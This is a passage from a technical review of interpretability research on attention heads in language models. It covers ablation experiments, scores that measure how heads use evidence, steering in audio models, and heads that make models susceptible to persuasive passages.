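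For deeper layers, the proof relies partly on an error estimate from sampled points, enlarged by a safety factor. The calculations are also slow, taking about 2,700 seconds per input for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. Most retrieval-head studies use models about 20 times that size and inputs of thousands of tokens.

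## Removing the selected heads

A head can attend closely to planted evidence even if the model doesn't depend on that head. Other heads may supply the same information, or later layers may not use the head's output. Researchers therefore ablate the selected heads to test whether the model depends on them. Ablating them usually harms performance more than ablating random heads. It is harder to establish what the selected heads contribute, because a model can fail a retrieval test for reasons other than losing its ability to retrieve.

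### The first masking experiments

Wu and colleagues switched off heads in order of copying score, a few more at a time, and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of random heads. Switching off the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle-test score to below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads lowered scores much less.

The errors changed as the researchers switched off more heads. When they switched off heads with copying scores above 0.4, the models began to retrieve only part of the needle, for example the sandwich but not Dolores Park. With more heads off, the models increasingly invented answers, such as "go to the beach". Sometimes a model instead quoted an irrelevant sentence from the haystack. This happened even with every head on, when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

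Wu and colleagues suggest that each head holds a small piece of the needle. But partial answers would also appear if every head carried the whole needle and removing some heads weakened the combined signal. Removing one head at a time and checking whether the same words go missing on every run would help distinguish the two explanations.

The damage was smaller on more ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions and answers about paragraphs from recent news articles, so that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 couldn't answer from memory. Removing retrieval heads lowered Mistral's F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two comparisons they report, while removing random heads had no significant effect.

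Wu and colleagues also tested the model on exam questions (MMLU), questions that require several documents (MuSiQue) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K). When the model wrote out its reasoning first, removing retrieval heads significantly hurt its performance, and it missed important information in the question. When it had to answer directly, removing either kind of head made little difference. They presume that direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers. That is plausible for MMLU but not for GSM8K, where the numbers in each problem appear only in the prompt. A possible explanation for GSM8K is that the model could rarely solve the problems without written reasoning, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

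### Query-focused heads and copying heads

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of head in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the top 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they had selected the copying heads on needle tests and the QRHeads on questions about chat histories. Eight heads are in both sets, so the difference must come from the other 24 in each.

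Timing is one possible explanation. QRHeads attend to the evidence while the model processes the question, and later heads, including copying heads, may depend on their output. Li and colleagues found that removal does more harm when the heads are also removed during prompt processing, which fits this explanation, but neither experiment tests it directly.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing 16 QRHeads also did more damage than removing 16 copying heads, but the gap narrowed at 32 heads. The two sets may share more heads at that size, as they do in Llama when the lists grow from 32 to 64. Or removing 32 heads of either kind may already disable most of the model's retrieval. Zhang and colleagues show a random-head baseline for Qwen but not for Llama.

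Later experiments included random controls. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* reports these accuracies on needle tests:

| Model | Heads removed | All heads | Retrieval heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The paper calls this a double dissociation, but that term normally requires a second task on which the pattern reverses, and this experiment had only one task. Removing the selected heads still had a clearly different effect from removing random heads, although the texts in the OLMo-2 test were no longer than 4,096 tokens.

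*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps, with records of earlier attempts at tasks in their prompts. Masking the top ten retrieval heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, or the top five in Llama-3.1-8B, substantially reduced the benefit of these records, while masking random heads had little effect. The retrieval heads therefore matter outside needle tests. To show that they matter specifically for using the records, researchers would also have to mask them in agents without records.

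### Four heads in a vision-language model

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, removed only four heads from Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested it on questions about small details in high-resolution images. Most of the model's layers use linear attention, so they scored the 128 heads in its eight full-attention layers.

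For each head, they measured the share of its attention to the image that fell inside a box around the evidence, *p<sub>G</sub>*, and the average share in two control boxes of the same area, *p<sub>C</sub>*. Apart from a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, the score is

$$\log p_G - \log p_C$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the image scores zero, no matter how much attention it gives the image in total. The researchers scored the heads on 96 questions that weren't part of the tests. When they repeated the ranking on questions from V\*, one of the benchmarks, six of the top eight heads were the same.

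They then set the output of the top four heads to zero and, for comparison, did the same to four random heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | All heads | Four random heads off | Four selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 84.8 | 83.2 | 69.1 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 84.0 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
| TreeBench | 49.6 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| All questions | 74.1 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

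Overall, removing the selected heads lowered performance by 13.2 points more than removing the random ones (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 15.5). The interval reflects variation between questions, but not between random sets of heads. The random heads match the selected ones by layer, but not by total attention to the image, which would be a stricter test.

In another experiment, the model had to choose an answer without reasoning. Wang and colleagues selected eight heads using half of the V\* questions, then removed them and tested the model on the other 95. Accuracy fell from 52.6% (50 correct) to 36.8% (35 correct). Removing eight random heads from the same layers left it at 52.6%.

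The researchers also compared the heads' attention to the evidence with their attention to an equally large part of the background as the model reasoned. A value of 0.50 means no preference. At words that stated a visual fact, the value was 0.77 in the first half of the reasoning and 0.72 in the second half. It was 0.50 at the final answer, so scoring the heads only there would have shown no preference for the evidence. On benchmark questions, where the researchers measured attention throughout the reasoning, the value fell from 0.71 in the first tenth to 0.61 in the last.

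This fading doesn't explain the model's mistakes by itself, because it was the same in correct and incorrect answers. The heads' total attention to the image also fell, mainly because the reasoning text took up more of their attention as it grew. When the researchers raised attention to the image to offset this, accuracy barely changed, at 74.2%. They conclude that the heads need to attend to the right place in the image, rather than to the image as a whole.

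### Training through the heads

If the selected heads help a model use evidence, strengthening them might improve the model. *From Interpretability to Performance* tests this with RetMask, a method that identifies retrieval heads by their copying score and switches them off in a copy of the model. The original and the masked copy answer the same instructions. Direct preference optimisation then trains the original to make its own answers more probable relative to the masked copy's.

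Models trained with RetMask were compared on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, with models trained the same way but using randomly chosen non-retrieval heads. The table shows the average scores at the longest text length tested for each model.

| Model | Text length | Before training | Retrieval heads masked | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |
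| Qwen3-8B | 128,000 | 44.73 | 45.62 | 45.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 64,000 | 25.00 | 25.59 | 23.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 64,000 | 35.07 | 35.54 | 34.34 |

RetMask improved all four models, but in Llama and Qwen3 part of the gain doesn't depend on which heads are masked. In Llama, masking retrieval heads raised the score by 2.28 points, and masking other heads raised it by 0.79. In Qwen3, the gains were 0.89 and 0.75 points, so choosing the retrieval heads made little difference. In the Olmo models, masking other heads lowered the scores. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

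Another control masked heads drawn at random from the whole model, which could include retrieval heads. For Qwen3 at 128,000 tokens, this control averages 45.86 in one of the paper's tables and 45.37 in another, but its seven task scores average 44.89. RetMask scored 45.62, so whether it beat the control depends on which figure is right.

The Llama results are the best evidence that retrieval heads matter for the training. Llama's score for writing answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for re-ranking passages from 13.73 to 18.16. Both tasks require the model to refer back to particular documents. The copying scores of the 40 masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the model improved on long texts without training on any.

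The researchers report larger gains in models whose copying scores are concentrated in fewer heads. They suggest that in other models, the remaining heads compensate for the masked ones, so the two answers differ less and the model has less to learn from. They observed this pattern in only four models, and they note that Olmo-3-7B-Think's scores aren't directly comparable with those of the others.

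Wang and colleagues trained attention itself. When the model's reasoning named an object marked in the image, such as a kite, they trained ten selected heads to attend to the object instead of an equally large part of the background. With *p(G)* for a head's attention share on the object and *p(B)* for its share on the background, the training minimises

$$-\log\frac{p(G)}{p(G)+p(B)}$$

averaged over the ten heads and the chosen words. The training had two stages. The model first learned from 65 of its own correct responses, in which only 44 tokens had an attention target. It then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, with the attention target still in place. Overall accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.6%.

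The evidence is stronger for the first stage. Adding the attention target there improved accuracy by 1.8 points after identical reinforcement learning, with a confidence interval of 0.5 to 2.9. Keeping the target during reinforcement learning added another 0.9 points, but the interval, −0.5 to 2.2, includes zero. Neither comparison applied the same target to other heads, so neither shows that these ten are the right ones to train.

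### Zero and average ablation

Damage from removing a head depends partly on what replaces its output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output on input *x* into its average over many reference inputs and the part that varies with the input:

$$o_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Setting a head's output to zero removes both *μ* and *δ*. Replacing it with the average removes only *δ*, the part that could contain information about a particular needle. Later layers were trained with *μ* present, so removing it can disturb them even if the head contributes nothing to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for this reason. Cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task meant keeping more parts if the others were set to zero.

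The choice between zero ablation and average ablation doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B. The GSM8K score fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with average ablation, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%. These are heads for mathematics, so the comparison would need to be repeated for retrieval heads.

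In needle tests, average ablation can put the answer back. If every reference prompt contains the sandwich sentence, the average output of a head that copies "sandwich" will contain "sandwich" too. The reference prompts should therefore contain many different needles, or none. Resample ablation, one of the methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses the head's output on another randomly chosen input instead of an average.

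Some methods of switching off a head don't fully remove its output. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) notes that earlier work on retrieval heads masked the query, which changes where a head attends but can leave it with an output. If the query is set to zero, for example, every dot product is zero, so the head attends equally to all tokens and still outputs the average of their values.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* warns that programming errors can also remove the wrong thing. Each head has its own block of numbers until the output matrix combines the blocks. Setting a block to zero after that step removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* avoids this by setting the heads' outputs to zero before the output matrix.

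### Backup heads

When one head is missing, others can partly make up for it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name. When the researchers removed them, some later heads, called backup heads, began to copy the name, though they had contributed little before.

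Other later heads normally make a name less probable when earlier heads already predict it. With the name movers removed, these heads suppressed the name less, which offset part of the damage without any new copying.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation on ordinary text by comparing a head's direct contribution to the next word's score with the change in that score after removing the head. If a head directly contributes 2.0 but the score falls by only 1.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.8. The paper found this self-repair in models of different sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers, but the repair was incomplete.

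Removing one head can make it seem less important than it is in the intact model, because backup heads can take over its role. Removing a whole group reduces this problem only if the group includes the backups. Selection by attention will miss a backup head that barely attends to the evidence while the main heads are working. Researchers could look for these heads by removing the top group and scoring the rest again. Lin and colleagues saw part of this effect when they switched off some heads from their fixed list and others on the list became active instead.

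### Damage to other abilities

Selected heads may matter for more than finding evidence. Before training Llama-3.1-8B with RetMask, the researchers removed increasing numbers of its top copying heads and tested it on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no long text or planted fact. The model's score declined when they removed 30 to 50 heads and fell below 0.1 when they removed more than 60. Masking too many heads made the model repeat itself incoherently.

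At that point, failing a needle test would not show a specific loss of retrieval. Zhang and colleagues removed 32 copying heads from the same model, which is below that number, so a general collapse probably doesn't explain their result. Removing the 32 QRHeads did far more damage on the needle test, and it would be useful to check whether it also harms mathematics.

The masked model also made mistakes on short prompts. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, it shortened the name to "Chengdu", which is a city. It did not follow a required answer format, and in a multiple-choice question it chose an answer and then contradicted itself. These heads seem to help the model keep track of earlier text of any kind, including instructions and its own reasoning. Patel and colleagues' multilingual experiments fit this interpretation, since removing 25 retrieval heads also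 harmed mathematical reasoning. A model that loses track of the question will fail the needle test even if it could still find the needle, so failing the test does not prove that the model has lost the ability to retrieve.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) keeps a head only if removing it hurts performance on the retrieval task more than on three matched control tasks. This excludes heads that matter equally for all four tasks, but a head could still pass simply because the retrieval task is harder and thus easier to disrupt.

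Accuracy also has upper and lower limits that can distort such comparisons. A model that scores 5% can't lose 20 points, and one that scores 100% may become much less confident before it makes any mistakes. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* encountered the lower limit in yes-or-no questions about sets of up to 50 images. As the sets grew, the intact model's accuracy approached chance, which left little room for ablation to lower it. Measuring the probability of the correct answer would show changes that accuracy misses.

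### A stress test across prompts

If removing a head harms one task much more than others, the head could perform the task's computation or only supply something that computation needs. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried to distinguish these two cases by moving head outputs between prompts.

He tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each kind of task, he looked for heads whose removal harmed performance on that task more than on any of the others. He then trained a simple classifier to identify the task from the heads' outputs. In a third test, he removed the heads and put back their original outputs, either only while the model processed the prompt or only while it produced the answer.

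Finally, he copied a head's output from one prompt to another. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should shift the model's answer towards the one that addition would give. As a control, he copied outputs between prompts that asked for the same computation in different words.

The heads for clock times in Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three tests. Removing the top five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, making it about 15% as probable as before. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486. For the leading head, Quirke repaired 82% of the damage by restoring its output during the prompt and 6% by restoring it only during the answer.

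The same head failed the transfer test. Moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but using its output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head's output had a broad effect on the scores, unrelated to addition. None of the heads or groups of heads in his main table passed the test cleanly.

The method can detect a transferable state in some conditions. When Quirke averaged a model's internal state over examples of a task and added the result to a prompt that didn't specify what to do, success rose from 27% to 80%. The same addition had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task. The receiving prompts in the transfer tests also specified a different computation, so the failures there don't prove that the heads carried nothing transferable. Quirke ran the full set of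 controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

Quirke's results show that a head can be necessary for a task, contain readable information about it and restore performance when put back, without carrying the computation to another prompt. Most of the masking experiments on retrieval heads test only whether the heads are necessary. Quirke's results don't show that retrieval heads would fail a transfer test, because he selected heads by the damage from removing them, not by attention mass, and his short prompts had no planted evidence.

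*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* uses a related test for retrieval. It copies a head's output from a prompt that asks for a fact into a prompt with the same text but a different question. If the fact becomes a more probable answer, the head's output can promote it even when the question is about something else. Quirke's results suggest adding a control that copies the output from a third question about the same text, because changing the prompt can raise the probability of many answers at once.

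## Attention to evidence compared with use of evidence

Removal experiments show that heads with high attention scores often matter, but researchers rarely examine the low-scoring heads, so the experiments don't show that attention is the best way to find the heads that matter. To test that, researchers have to compare attention with another measure, such as a head's output or how the model's answer changes when they alter the head.

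### Scoring what a head writes

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a score, LOCOS, that measures how much a head raises the probability of the right answer by reading the needle. They designed it for questions that the model can't answer by copying the words it attends to. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" in the needle and makes the right answer, "Yuki", more likely. The copying score doesn't count this contribution because the text the head attends to doesn't match the answer.

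A model calculates a score, or logit, for each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that token. LOCOS starts by calculating how much a head adds to the logit of the correct token *y* by reading the token at position *j*:

$$\phi_{t,j} = u_y \cdot \left(a_{t,j}\,W_O v_j\right)$$

Here *a* is the attention weight, *v<sub>j</sub>* the value vector, *W<sub>O</sub>* the head's output matrix and *u<sub>y</sub>* the vector for the answer token. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, a head with an attention weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention alone would put the first one higher, even though it contributes less.

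The next step adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. With *n* tokens in the needle and *N* in the whole input, this is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

Suppose a 20-token needle contributes 1.5 and the other 2,000 tokens contribute 10 in total. A typical stretch of 20 tokens then contributes 0.1, and subtracting this from the needle's contribution gives 1.4. The subtraction lowers the score of heads that favour the answer wherever they attend.

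Finally, the researchers average these differences over all steps at which the model writes a correct answer token. They include only trials in which the output contains more than half of the correct answer's words. Each trial takes one run of the model.

LOCOS counts only a head's direct effect on the final vector, so a head that passes evidence to a later head, which then writes the answer, may receive a low score. This could favour late layers, where the top LOCOS heads are concentrated in several models. Gema and colleagues checked this in two models by ranking heads with activation patching instead. The top heads were again in the upper layers, but the two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore claim only that the LOCOS heads are important as a group.

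### LOCOS compared with attention scores

The researchers selected heads using texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens from NoLiMa, a needle benchmark that requires understanding the needle's meaning. They then ablated the heads and tested the model on 800 other NoLiMa trials. The table shows Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L scores, which compare the wording of the model's answer with that of the correct one.

| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
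|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads, across all set sizes | 0.358 to 0.402 |
| 50 copying heads, selected on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| 50 copying heads, selected on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| 50 heads with the largest attention contrast | 0.148 |
| 50 LOCOS heads | 0.000 |

The paper's main comparison is between LOCOS and the copying heads at 0.292. The attention contrast tests more closely whether attention is enough, because it uses the same calculation as LOCOS but with the attention weight in place of the contribution to the answer. About half of the difference between 0.292 and zero comes from replacing the copying score with this contrast, and the other half from including what the heads write.

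The advantage of LOCOS over the attention contrast varies between models. After ablation of 50 heads, Qwen3-32B scored 0.077 when the heads were selected by LOCOS and 0.346 when they were selected by the attention contrast. Ablating the LOCOS heads also lowered the score more in Gemma-3-12B, but the two methods had similar effects in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, however, ablating 20 heads selected by attention lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. The main comparisons don't include QRscore.

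The test also doesn't match the score. Gema and colleagues call their intervention mean ablation, but they average each head's query, so each head can still produce output. Replacing the heads' outputs would test more directly whether the model depends on them.

One could also object that LOCOS selects heads that push the model towards the answer, so removing them is bound to make the answer less likely. To address this, the researchers ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they interpret as heads that support the answer by reading text outside the needle. Performance stayed near normal. But a head can also get a negative score by making the answer less likely when it reads the needle, as the suppressing heads in *Copy Suppression* do. Removing such heads probably wouldn't hurt performance, so the control only partly answers the objection.

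The LOCOS heads affected retrieval much more than other abilities. Ablating them left accuracy near normal on simple arithmetic and factual questions, such as which country Paris is in. It lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires following an object through a long story. Across the six models and these two benchmarks, ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy more than ablating other sets of heads in six of the 12 cases. On MuSiQue, ablating copying heads lowered it more in both Gemma models and OLMo.

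### Tracking one speaker among six

Different attention scores can also identify different heads as the ones that follow the evidence. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) compared two scores in audio language models, which answer questions about recordings. In each recording, six people spoke in turn for about five seconds each, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. Three models did this correctly in 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing.

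Das asked about each speaker in turn and measured how much attention each head gave to each speaker's segment from the last token of the prompt. A head's mass is its average attention to the right segment, meaning that of the speaker asked about. This is like QRscore but measured from a single token. A head's selectivity is the right segment's share of its attention to all six segments. For example, a head that always puts 0.15 on every segment has a mass of 0.15 and a selectivity of one sixth. A head that puts 0.10 on the right segment and 0.01 on each of the others has a lower mass of 0.10 but a selectivity of two thirds.

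Das defined the tracking heads as the 100 with the highest selectivity. To test them, he raised their attention to one speaker's segment and lowered it for the other five, then checked whether the model described the chosen speaker. He repeated the test with the 100 heads with the highest mass.

| | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on both lists | 69 | 37 | 4 |
| Expected by chance | 10 | 6 | 10 |
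| Chosen speaker described, tracking heads | 98.3% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Chosen speaker described, mass heads | 64.7% | 80.7% | 1.7% |
| No identifiable speaker, tracking heads | 1.3% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| No identifiable speaker, mass heads | 14.3% | 15.3% | 69.7% |

The 100 heads with the highest mass scores include most of the tracking heads in Qwen2-Audio, about a third in SALMONN and almost none in Ultravox. In SALMONN, the median tracking head is at the 92nd percentile of the mass score, just below the top-100 cut-off at the 94th. In Ultravox, it is at the 51st percentile.

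Steering the mass heads in Ultravox made the model perform worse than it did without intervention, when it described the right speaker in 8.0% of trials and no identifiable speaker in 40.0%. However, its mass heads are in much earlier layers than its tracking heads (average layer 6.2, compared with 22.8). Das didn't test random heads from those early layers, so the failure could come from steering at that depth rather than from using the score to choose heads.

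Accounting for what the heads write helped a little. When Das multiplied each attention weight by the size of the vector the head would write, the mass heads' success in Ultravox rose from 1.7% to 20.3%, but the tracking heads still did far better. Choosing the most selective heads isn't the best possible rule either. When Das steered only the 50 tracking heads in Ultravox that attended least to the audio, he succeeded in 85.0% of trials, compared with 64.3% for the 50 most selective heads.

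Steering shows what a model can do when someone changes its attention, which may differ from how it normally uses the heads. In Ultravox, at a steering strength where the effect had already levelled off, only 17% of the extra attention on the chosen segment came from the other speakers, and the rest came about equally from the written prompt and the attention sink. Das also ran all three models at reduced (4-bit) precision, which may have changed the rankings.

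### The text model's heads

The tracking heads mostly come from the text models that the audio models are based on. Das gave the text models a written version of the task, with six labelled passages and a question about one of them. He picked their 100 most selective heads, then steered the audio-model heads that had the same layer and head numbers.

| | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|
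| Heads shared by audio and text lists | 66 | 74 | 71 |
| Expected by chance, matched by layer | 24.5 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Success with the text model's heads | 95.0% | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Success with 100 random heads | 12.5% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Success with only the shared heads | 97.5% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| Success with equally many random tracking heads | 93.6% | 86.4% | 91.7% |

For Ultravox, the shared heads are the same components, because its developers left the text model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unchanged. SALMONN's developers adapted its text model slightly. Qwen2-Audio's text and audio parts were trained together, and its text model isn't available in its original form, so Das used a related model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, instead. The head numbers matched even though the weights differed, which suggests that similar functions can stay in the same positions through substantial further training.

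The shared heads are enough to steer the models, but this doesn't show that they work because they are shared. A random selection of the same number of tracking heads did nearly as well in two models and better in SALMONN. Most such selections consist largely of shared heads, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Random controls again varied widely, with success rates from 0.8% to 65.0% across five random sets of 29 heads from the same layers of Ultravox. The ranking of tracking heads was much steadier, and 94 of Ultravox's 100 tracking heads recurred on a new set of recordings. Das points out that this recurrence measures how repeatable the ranking is, not whether the heads do the task.

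### Attention to outdated records

A model may attend to text that has no effect on its answer. Allchin (2026) tested this in *Learning What Matters*, with blocks of text instead of heads. He trained five small transformers, each with 10.7 million parameters, to look up values in 32 blocks. Each block held one record, made up of a key and its value. In one task, several records had the same key and only the last was correct.

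For each example, Allchin compared two sets of blocks. The attention set was the smallest set that received 90% of the attention from the answer position to the blocks, averaged or pooled over heads and layers. He found the other set by masking blocks so the model couldn't read them. It contained every block that was enough on its own for the model to answer correctly or, if there was none, every block whose removal changed the answer.

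In all five models, the attention set included an outdated record in every example. It contained 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, while the set found by masking contained 1.4 to 1.6. Part of this difference comes from the 90% threshold, which can add many blocks that each receive little attention. The outdated records are better evidence that attention differs from use, because they received attention but were not needed. When no other record had the same key, the block with the most attention was the right one in 99% of examples.

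Attention from the answer can also miss evidence the model needs. In a harder task, one record pointed to a second, which pointed to a third containing the answer. Four of the five models solved this almost perfectly. Allchin trained small networks, called routers, to select three blocks and hid the rest from the model. Accuracy was 36% to 98%, depending on the model, when the routers were trained to imitate the model's attention, and at least 99% when they were trained on the known evidence.

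The attention-based routers often left out the middle record. Earlier layers had already followed the link at another position, so the answer position didn't need to attend to that record. Allchin recovered the missing record by tracing attention backwards through the layers, and routers trained on this trace reached 98% to 99%.

Larger models also attended to outdated records. Yi-1.5-9B answered every question about conflicting facts correctly, although it gave an outdated record more attention than the current one in 72% of examples. Masking the current record always changed its answer. Gemma-2-9B answered only 56% correctly, but its accuracy rose to at least 98% when a router trained on the known evidence kept just two records, so the outdated records had evidently interfered with its answers.

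Pooling attention over heads can hide a head that finds the evidence. In a natural-language task with two linked records, attention pooled over all heads ranked both records at the top in at most a tenth of the examples that the models solved. A single head, chosen on other examples, did so in 39% to 71% of them. Allchin chose this head in two ways, using the known positions of the evidence or the effects of masking, and got the same head both ways in all three models.

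### More attention and more wrong answers

More attention to a passage can accompany worse performance, even when the passage affects the answer. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true.

The researchers measured the attention from the prompt's last token to each of 500 false claims, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, this attention was higher on average when the model answered wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine models, and remained so after the researchers adjusted for the claim's length. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the average was 0.071 for wrong answers and 0.038 for correct ones.

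The models often seem to have answered whether the claim was true instead of the question they were asked. When they checked the facts in their written reasoning, they answered 25.1% of questions about false claims correctly, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four ways of expressing belief. The extra attention may therefore reflect models using the claim for the wrong task.

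Nguyen and Salim tested the causal role of attention by reducing it while the model answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised overall accuracy on the belief questions from 73.9% to 82.4%. Accuracy on questions about whether the claims were true hardly changed, so the model hadn't simply become more likely to say yes. In the other nine models, reducing attention had little or no effect, or made performance worse. The correlation is widespread, but there is clear evidence of a causal effect in only one model. The experiment changed every head at once, so it doesn't show which heads were responsible.

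### Selecting heads by intervention

Researchers can select heads by the effect of altering them instead of by their attention scores. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. They gave the model strings of symbols, such as 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As, then changed the numbers to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. They measured how much this shifted the model's preference between two possible next words, which they called the count effect.

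They first shortlisted heads by how much their output favoured one word over the other, much as LOCOS does. After testing these heads one at a time, they built up a set of at most 12. At each step they added the head that gave the best result on two tests:

- **Removal:** how much of the count effect disappears when they set the selected heads' output to zero.
- **Recovery:** how closely they can reproduce the count effect by patching in the heads' average output from prompts with the other count.

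With Δ for the original count effect and Δ<sub>abl</sub> for the effect after ablation, the removal score is

$$1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}$$

Sets of one to 12 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect, depending on how the symbols were ordered.

The researchers then tested whether heads selected on symbols mattered for written evidence. The model read 16 short reports and had to say whether more of them supported one state than another, such as open or closed. The researchers balanced statements such as "the item is open" with "the item is not closed", so that counting the words "open" and "closed" wouldn't give the answer. The model was right 77.2% of the time.

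| Eight heads ablated | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Selected on written reports | 15.2 |
| Selected on symbols, with yes/no answers | 8.2 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

Removing the heads selected on symbols also impairs the model on written reports, but only about half as much as removing heads selected on reports. Both tasks required a yes or no answer, so some of these heads may help produce the answer without using the evidence. The choice of answer words also matters. When the answers were "cat" and "dog", removing heads selected with a different pair of words cut the count effect by only 38%, compared with 64% for heads selected with "cat" and "dog". In a further experiment with three models, removing heads selected on symbols lowered accuracy on reports by 4.9 to 8.6 points. The researchers don't give confidence intervals for these losses.

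They also separately patched where the heads attended and what the heads wrote. Patching only what the heads wrote gave a recovery score of 0.85 to 0.92 for three of the four symbol orders, where 1 is complete recovery. Patching only where they attended gave 0.12 to 0.35, so a score based on attention would miss most of what these heads contribute.

In another task, attention explains most of the effect. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly until they read a persuasive passage supporting a wrong option. For each head *h*, they replaced its output in the persuaded run with its output from a run without the persuasion, and measured the average gain in the probability of the correct option:

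$$R(h) = \text{mean}\left(p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{persuaded}}\right)$$

The researchers selected heads only by this causal effect, and they call the few with high values decision heads. They examined attention afterwards to find out how these heads affected the answer. In Llama-3, restoring the full output of the main decision head (layer 17, head 24) raised the probability of the correct option by 47.3 percentage points, while restoring only its attention weights raised it by 42.1 points.

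The decision heads copy whichever answer option they attend to. Earlier heads attend to keywords in the persuasive passage, such as "Nigeria", and change the vectors at the answer options, which leads the decision heads to attend to the wrong option. If researchers treated the persuasive passage as the planted evidence and scored heads by how much they attended to it, they might find the earlier heads and miss the decision heads.

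Sun and colleagues identified the earlier heads by combining causal tests with attention. They located the important layers by patching outputs at the answer options, found a small set of heads there that changed the model's choice, and checked that these heads attended to the persuasive keywords. Both kinds of evidence are needed because a head can attend to a keyword without affecting the answer, or affect the answer without attending to the keyword.

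Training a small change to how the decision heads matched options made four models harder to persuade. Their accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points, and they kept at least 95% of their answers to unpersuasive prompts. The same training on random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

### Heads with several functions

A head's score on one task may describe only part of what it does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for examining heads across many kinds of text. They used it to look again at a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line. They found three behaviours:

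- In years that the model splits into two tokens, such as 1 and 776, the head attends from the second token to the first.
- In long words that the model splits, such as "interpret" and "ability", it attends from a later part to an earlier one.
- At the end of a line, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model calculate the line's width.

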